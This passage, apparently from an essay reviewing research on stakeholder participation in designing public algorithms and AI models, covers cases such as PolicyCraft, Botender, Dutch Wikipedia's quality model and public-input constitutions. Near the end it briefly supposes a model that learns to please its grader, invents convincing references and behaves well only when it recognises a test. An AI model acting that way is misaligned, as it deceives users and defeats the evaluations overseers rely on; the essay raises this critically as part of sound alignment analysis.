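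The misreading of frontline workers may be part of a wider pattern that Kawakami and others call "AI failure loops" in a 2026 paper on devalued work. According to the summary in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026), organizations undervalue the expertise of frontline workers in jobs associated with women, and this affects how they design, evaluate and deploy AI in a self-reinforcing cycle. Inviting these workers to a meeting won't break the loop if the people running the meeting discount what they say.

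*Studying Up* recommends training managers to work with frontline staff and communities, with Arnstein's ladder as part of the training. It also calls for public money and for ways for agencies to report that they can't afford to follow federal guidance. These measures are sensible for officials who want to share power, but an official who doesn't could complete the training and carry on as before.

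### Saying no

Outside critics doubt that better methods will be enough. Pandey and Saxena credit Sloane and colleagues' "Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning," among others, with showing that participation can lend legitimacy to decisions that people never had the power to contest. In 2023, Delgado and colleagues surveyed more than 80 papers and found that most projects only consulted people for information. Much of Zhu's work fits that description. The child welfare workshops and housing interviews gave people unusual freedom to criticize a system, but no formal power over it.

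Pandey and Saxena argue that consultation rarely leads to more because an agency can account only for what it records, and it chooses the categories before anyone speaks. A worry about data security fits those categories, but "don't build this" often doesn't. Pandey and Saxena looked for this pattern in 22 documents about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland.

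In a published FAQ, Allegheny County called community engagement "a priority" and counted six meetings devoted to the project. The outside stakeholders named in an evaluation included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents listed affected families as participants. In Detroit, the police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Campaigners opposed the contract for years, but the council voted to extend it in September 2020. A 2021 ordinance then required a hearing and a council vote before the police adopted new surveillance technology, but it made an exception for urgent circumstances and let the police define them.

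Oakland gave its residents more protection. Its council can approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute the difference to four conditions: the law allowed a binding refusal in advance, the reviewing body was independent of the police, the city had to make the case for the technology, and reviews continued every year.

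The commission only advises the elected council, which makes the decisions. This is close to consultation on Arnstein's ladder, but the arrangement can still hold the police to account because they can't lawfully proceed without going through it. But a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission requested. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue those documents.

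These cases support the claim that legal power matters, but they don't show which of the four conditions matters most, because only Oakland met them. Official documents are also incomplete evidence of influence, since an objection that nobody wrote down may still have changed an official's mind. Pandey and Saxena say a single public system in which co-design alone produced real accountability would refute their argument, but they found none in the literature they reviewed.

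Zhu's work answers part of this criticism. The child welfare workshops let participants reject the models outright, and the researchers reported that rejection as a finding. The guidebook makes "no" a possible recommendation from the start, so a refusal can enter the official record. Neither gives affected people the power to enforce a refusal. A director in *Studying Up* had that power and stopped a child welfare tool after wondering how it would have treated the director's own family, who had once been reported to child services. A colleague thought the director had misjudged the tool and that it would have rated the family low-risk. Anyone with a right to refuse can use it mistakenly, which is a good reason to require an explanation and allow an appeal, but not to reserve the right for directors.

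### Who counts as a stakeholder

If participation is to carry real power, it matters who qualifies as a stakeholder. Value sensitive design and Zhu's 2018 method both include anyone who uses a system or is affected by it. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) test this definition on an imagined tool that predicts reoffending for use in sentencing. The owner of a for-profit prison qualifies, because longer sentences bring in more money. A legislator who makes sentencing policy may not qualify, if the tool never affects them personally. The paper illustrates this with a legislator elected by the people of Earth who lives on a planet light-years away.

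The objection about the prison owner is more serious for Zhu's method than for value sensitive design in general, because the 2018 rule for conflicts drops any option that some stakeholders strongly oppose. Since the method has no test of legitimacy, a prison owner who counted as a stakeholder could block a version of the tool that sent fewer people to prison.

Ajmani and colleagues propose to count only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. That excludes the prison owner only because the owner hasn't paid for the tool. An owner who helped fund it would have a contract and so a claim to be heard. Moral obligation is a more promising test, but people who disagree about a sentencing tool will often disagree about who is owed what. Ajmani and colleagues also consider giving priority to marginalized groups, so that a defendant from a racial minority would come before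 the prison owner. This settles the example, but not a conflict between two marginalized people, such as a parent and child in a welfare case.

Part of the difficulty is that the word "stakeholder" covers everyone who should have any role. Being affected by a system is a good reason to be heard, since even a prison owner may know something useful about how prison sentences work in practice, but it is a much weaker reason to hold a veto.

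## What stakeholder participation can contribute to AI alignment

Deciding who should have a say is harder for general-purpose AI models, which affect far more people than one agency's risk score does. It is also part of the alignment problem, which involves choosing the goals and values a system should have and then making the system pursue them. Either step can go wrong. The housing algorithm may have predicted emergency room visits quite accurately, but workers complained that visits were the wrong thing to predict. Conversely, a company could choose good values for a chatbot and then train one that only appears to hold them.

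Zhu's work is mainly about choosing goals and values. It can also help with checking a system's behavior, since a caseworker who overrides a score may be catching a mistake. It doesn't provide a method for training a large model to adopt a value.

Zhu does not appear to have published a general view of AI alignment, AI safety or advanced AI. None of the papers and talks listed in Zhu's June 2026 CV has "alignment" or "AI safety" in its title. Zhu's closest work is a short paper about Wikipedia, written with Aaron Halfaker and others, that criticizes how alignment researchers frame their problem. Applying Zhu's case for participation to general-purpose models therefore means extrapolating from work on much smaller systems.

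### Writing rules by arguing over cases

PolicyCraft, a website where a community writes its own rules, helps people tell whether they disagree about a rule's wording or about what it should permit. They may agree on one but not the other. In *PolicyCraft* (2024), Kuo, Chen and colleagues tested the website with students writing rules for the use of generative AI in their courses. Zhu was one of the paper's two senior authors.

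An organizer enters a few initial rules. Suppose one lets students use AI freely for coding assignments if they credit it. A student who sees a problem adds a case, such as someone who has AI write the entire assignment and credits it. The student labels the case to show whether the rule as written allows it, disallows it, or is unclear. Separately, the student votes on whether the class should allow it and gives a reason. Others vote too, and they see earlier votes only after casting their own. If the label and the majority vote conflict, a warning appears on the case. Anyone can then edit the rule, checking whether the change alters the labels on its other cases. Finally, editing stops and the students vote each rule up or down.

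Two co-authors ran a three-day trial in classes they taught, randomly assigning half of each class to PolicyCraft and half to a version without the features for cases. The team counted a rule as well supported if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of participants. In the first class, 14 of the 19 PolicyCraft rules met this threshold, compared with 7 of 31 in the other group. In the second class, the figures were 8 of 11 and 7 of 19.

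The team also measured consensus using Shannon entropy, −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q), where p and q are the shares of votes for and against a rule. A unanimous vote scores 0, an even split scores 1, and a vote of 18 to 1 scores about 0.3. The average was lower with PolicyCraft in both classes, at 0.47 versus 0.64 in one and 0.27 versus 0.50 in the other.

In the second class, both groups produced about the same number of well-supported rules, so PolicyCraft's advantage there was mainly that its users wrote fewer unpopular ones. The trial also had only four groups, and one or two persuasive students could have affected many of a group's votes. Consensus doesn't guarantee quality either. Students from outside the classes rated the two sets of rules about equally, and one found the PolicyCraft set "a little too comprehensive." The clearest benefit was that PolicyCraft users found it easier to understand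 why people disagreed.

The instructors combined and rewrote the best-supported rules, asked the students for comments, and made the result official. One of the students' rules banned AI-generated grading and feedback, which shows why it matters that the instructors made the final decision.

### Designing an agent together

*Botender* (Kuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach to an AI agent's behavior, whereas the students wrote rules for people. Communities on Discord, a chat platform, use bots to welcome members, answer questions and enforce rules, but outsiders usually build them. Botender lets members write a bot's instructions in plain English. Each task has a trigger, which describes when the bot should act, and an action. One agent checks whether each new message matches a trigger, and another carries out the action.

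Any member with permission can propose or edit a task. Botender then searches the wording for vague phrases, overly narrow phrases, and instructions that might harm the community, for instance by discouraging people from posting. For each weakness, a language model writes a message that might expose the problem, the bot replies, and another check tests whether the reply shows the problem. Members see five of these exchanges and mark the replies as good or bad. They must judge at least one before they can save an edit or vote to deploy it. Botender reruns the saved cases after every edit, so members can see whether fixing one problem has brought back another. By default, a change needs three votes before anyone can deploy it.

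In an online test, 90 people compared Botender's cases with ordinary test cases for the same instructions, without knowing which were which. Most thought Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the bot. Then 31 members of six Discord communities used the system for five days. They deployed 69 tasks and saved 800 test cases, 95% of which Botender had generated. One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting bot" after seeing how its replies dismissed people's feelings. Another had doubts about a task that mentioned religion, but approved it after seeing that the test replies were appropriate. In both groups, people learned more about what they wanted by seeing what the bot would do.

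Thirty of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender. But the team had paid each of them $100 and required daily work on proposals, so the amount of activity is poor evidence of what communities would do on their own. The six servers had 594 members, and the other 563 neither helped design the bots nor answered the survey about them.

Server administrators decide whether to install Botender and who may edit the bot. The one participant who didn't want to continue had higher administrative rights than other members and wanted to remove tasks without their votes. Kuo and colleagues point out that a server could satisfy this person by requiring only one vote and letting a single administrator do all the editing. They acknowledge that the software can't overcome a community's existing power structure. Members also control only the bot's instructions. OpenAI decided how to train the underlying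 model, GPT-4.1, which has since been superseded.

### Revising the standard along with the model

In *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream*, Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues (2025) describe a longer case of people discovering what they want from a system by watching it work. Some editors of Dutch Wikipedia wanted a model to rate the quality of articles, but they had labels only for the best and worst articles and had been discussing the levels in between since 2004. They were reluctant to adopt English Wikipedia's quality scale.

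The developers and a small group of editors began with a deliberately crude scale of five levels, from A down to E, and defined the middle level, C, by an article's length. They trained a model on this scale and posted its ratings of 100 articles for comment. One editor noticed that an article rated C seemed to meet the criteria but deserved a D because it was poorly sourced. The editors rewrote the scale, and three of them labeled each of another 100 articles. They disagreed about 56. Some had strictly applied a rule that any article above level E needs a source, so after discussion the group required a source only at level C and above and relaxed what counted as one. The third version of the model, trained on 160 articles, was 80.8% accurate.

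One editor also ran a page for "strange ducks", predictions that looked odd to people using the model in their daily work. For each, the group asked whether the model had misapplied the scale, the scale was wrong, or the editors needed to rethink what they meant by quality. Halfaker and colleagues conclude that alignment researchers should stop treating a written standard as fixed, because a community develops its standards partly by seeing a model apply them.

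This is a good point about choosing values, since rules written in advance will miss cases nobody imagined. But people can also revise a standard to excuse a model's mistakes. If a model overrates unsourced articles and editors gradually accept its ratings, the model will match the standard more closely, but the articles will be no better. The Dutch editors had some protection against this because they could read an article and judge it themselves, while people overseeing an AI whose work they can't check would have much less.

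### Public input into general-purpose models

AI companies have consulted many more people about values, but given them less power over the result. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into technology, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a site where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that they turned widely supported statements into a "constitution" and trained a model on it. That model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did equally well in language and mathematics. Anthropic remained free to use or ignore the results. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

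*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise in which OpenAI asked over 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible responses to contentious prompts. OpenAI then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Based on this comparison, it made some changes to the Model Spec and rejected or postponed others.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they decided | Who could overrule them |
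|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyCraft trial | 32 students in two classes | Draft rules on using AI in the course | Their instructors |
| Botender trial | 31 members of six Discord servers | What the bot does, and when | Server administrators |
| Dutch Wikipedia | Volunteer editors | The quality scale and labels for articles | Developers, on the model's design |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Which proposed rules had wide support | Anthropic |
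| OpenAI's exercise | Over 1,000 people from several countries | Which responses they preferred | OpenAI |

Both companies' exercises count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The Dutch editors had the most power, partly because each could also leave the model's predictions switched off.

### A billion users

Dutch Wikipedia's editors belong to a community with established ways of settling disputes. A model with a billion users has no such community, so it is unclear whom its developer should consult or who could agree on everyone's behalf.

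One reply is to take a random sample, since 1,000 people are enough to estimate the share who hold an opinion to within about three percentage points, whether the population is a million or a billion. But a group that makes up 0.1% of a billion users has a million members, and the sample would include about one of them. Small groups may know things that the majority doesn't, as people who had been homeless did in the housing study, so a developer would have to recruit their members deliberately, as Zhu's teams have done. Sampling also gives the participants no authority over everyone else, who never chose them as representatives.

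Another reply is to let each community make its own choices within limits that apply to everyone. This suits decisions about a bot's jokes or a server's rules, but it doesn't settle the limits, such as whether a community may use its agent to harass outsiders. Those limits most need wide agreement. Even within a single community, Kuo and colleagues leave open how to extend Botender to a group as large as Wikimedia's Discord server, which has nearly 10,000 members.

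The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* warns that if public input is dismissed as "too hard" for complex systems, people could gradually lose influence over those systems. The project had groups of non-experts contribute to AI guidelines. Its organizers learned that a democratic process also needs to offer people clear value and include a plan for reaching them. This work is a good reason to keep experimenting, but it doesn't show that any existing method can represent a billion people.

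### From agreed values to trained behavior

Even if everyone agreed on what values a model should have, training might not instill them. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may therefore learn to seek the grader's approval for its own sake.

A public constitution could fail because it would influence training through the grader, and the model might learn to satisfy the grader without adopting the constitution's values. If the constitution calls for honesty but the grader can't check references, a convincing invented reference could score higher than an admission of doubt, and training would then make the model more likely to invent references.

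Choosing values well still matters, because reliable training toward a bad target would only produce a more effective version of the housing algorithm. *Collective Constitutional AI* also offers some evidence that training on public input can change a model's behavior, at least on tests of bias. Stakeholders can help check models too. Wikibench lets editors build the data for evaluating a model, and Botender's users judge its replies before deploying it.

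These checks should catch many ordinary mistakes. They would be less useful against a model that had learned to please graders, since it could behave well whenever it recognized a test. Reports from daily use, like the strange ducks, are harder for a model to anticipate, but users can report only the mistakes they can see. Participation can't replace the technical work needed to find out what a model has learned.

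### Personal and shared agents

Giving each person an agent that follows that person's own values would not remove the need for collective choices in bail or child welfare, as Zhu and colleagues pointed out in 2018, because one system's decisions affect many people at once.

Personal agents avoid that problem when each can decide independently for its user. But if the users share resources, their agents can still leave everyone worse off.

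Suppose ten farmers draw on one reservoir, and an extra unit of water is worth $10 to the farmer who takes it but costs the group $20, or $2 each. An agent working for one farmer takes the water, because that farmer comes out $8 ahead. If all ten agents do the same, each farmer gains $10 but loses $20, so all of them are worse off even though every agent served its user faithfully. An agent working for all ten would not take the extra water.

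This example goes beyond the 2018 argument, which concerned a single system. Here every farmer has an agent, and serving each person's values separately still isn't enough. A shared agent is also difficult, because someone must decide how it weighs one user's interests against another's. Its users would have a strong claim to take part in that decision.

Zhu's recent guidance on agents focuses on the individual user. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives 14 principles from 106 earlier papers. For example, users should be able to override an agent at any point, and its memory should record their goals and values as well as their past actions. The team also rated nine agents then in use on a scale from −2 to +2. ChatGPT had the highest average, 1.14. The agents did worst at preventing unhealthy dependency, averaging −1.22. Each published rating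 came from a single evaluator, so the scores illustrate how to apply the principles but are not a reliable ranking.

None of the 14 principles covers people an agent affects but doesn't serve, such as the other farmers on the reservoir. The 2018 method would have counted such people as stakeholders.
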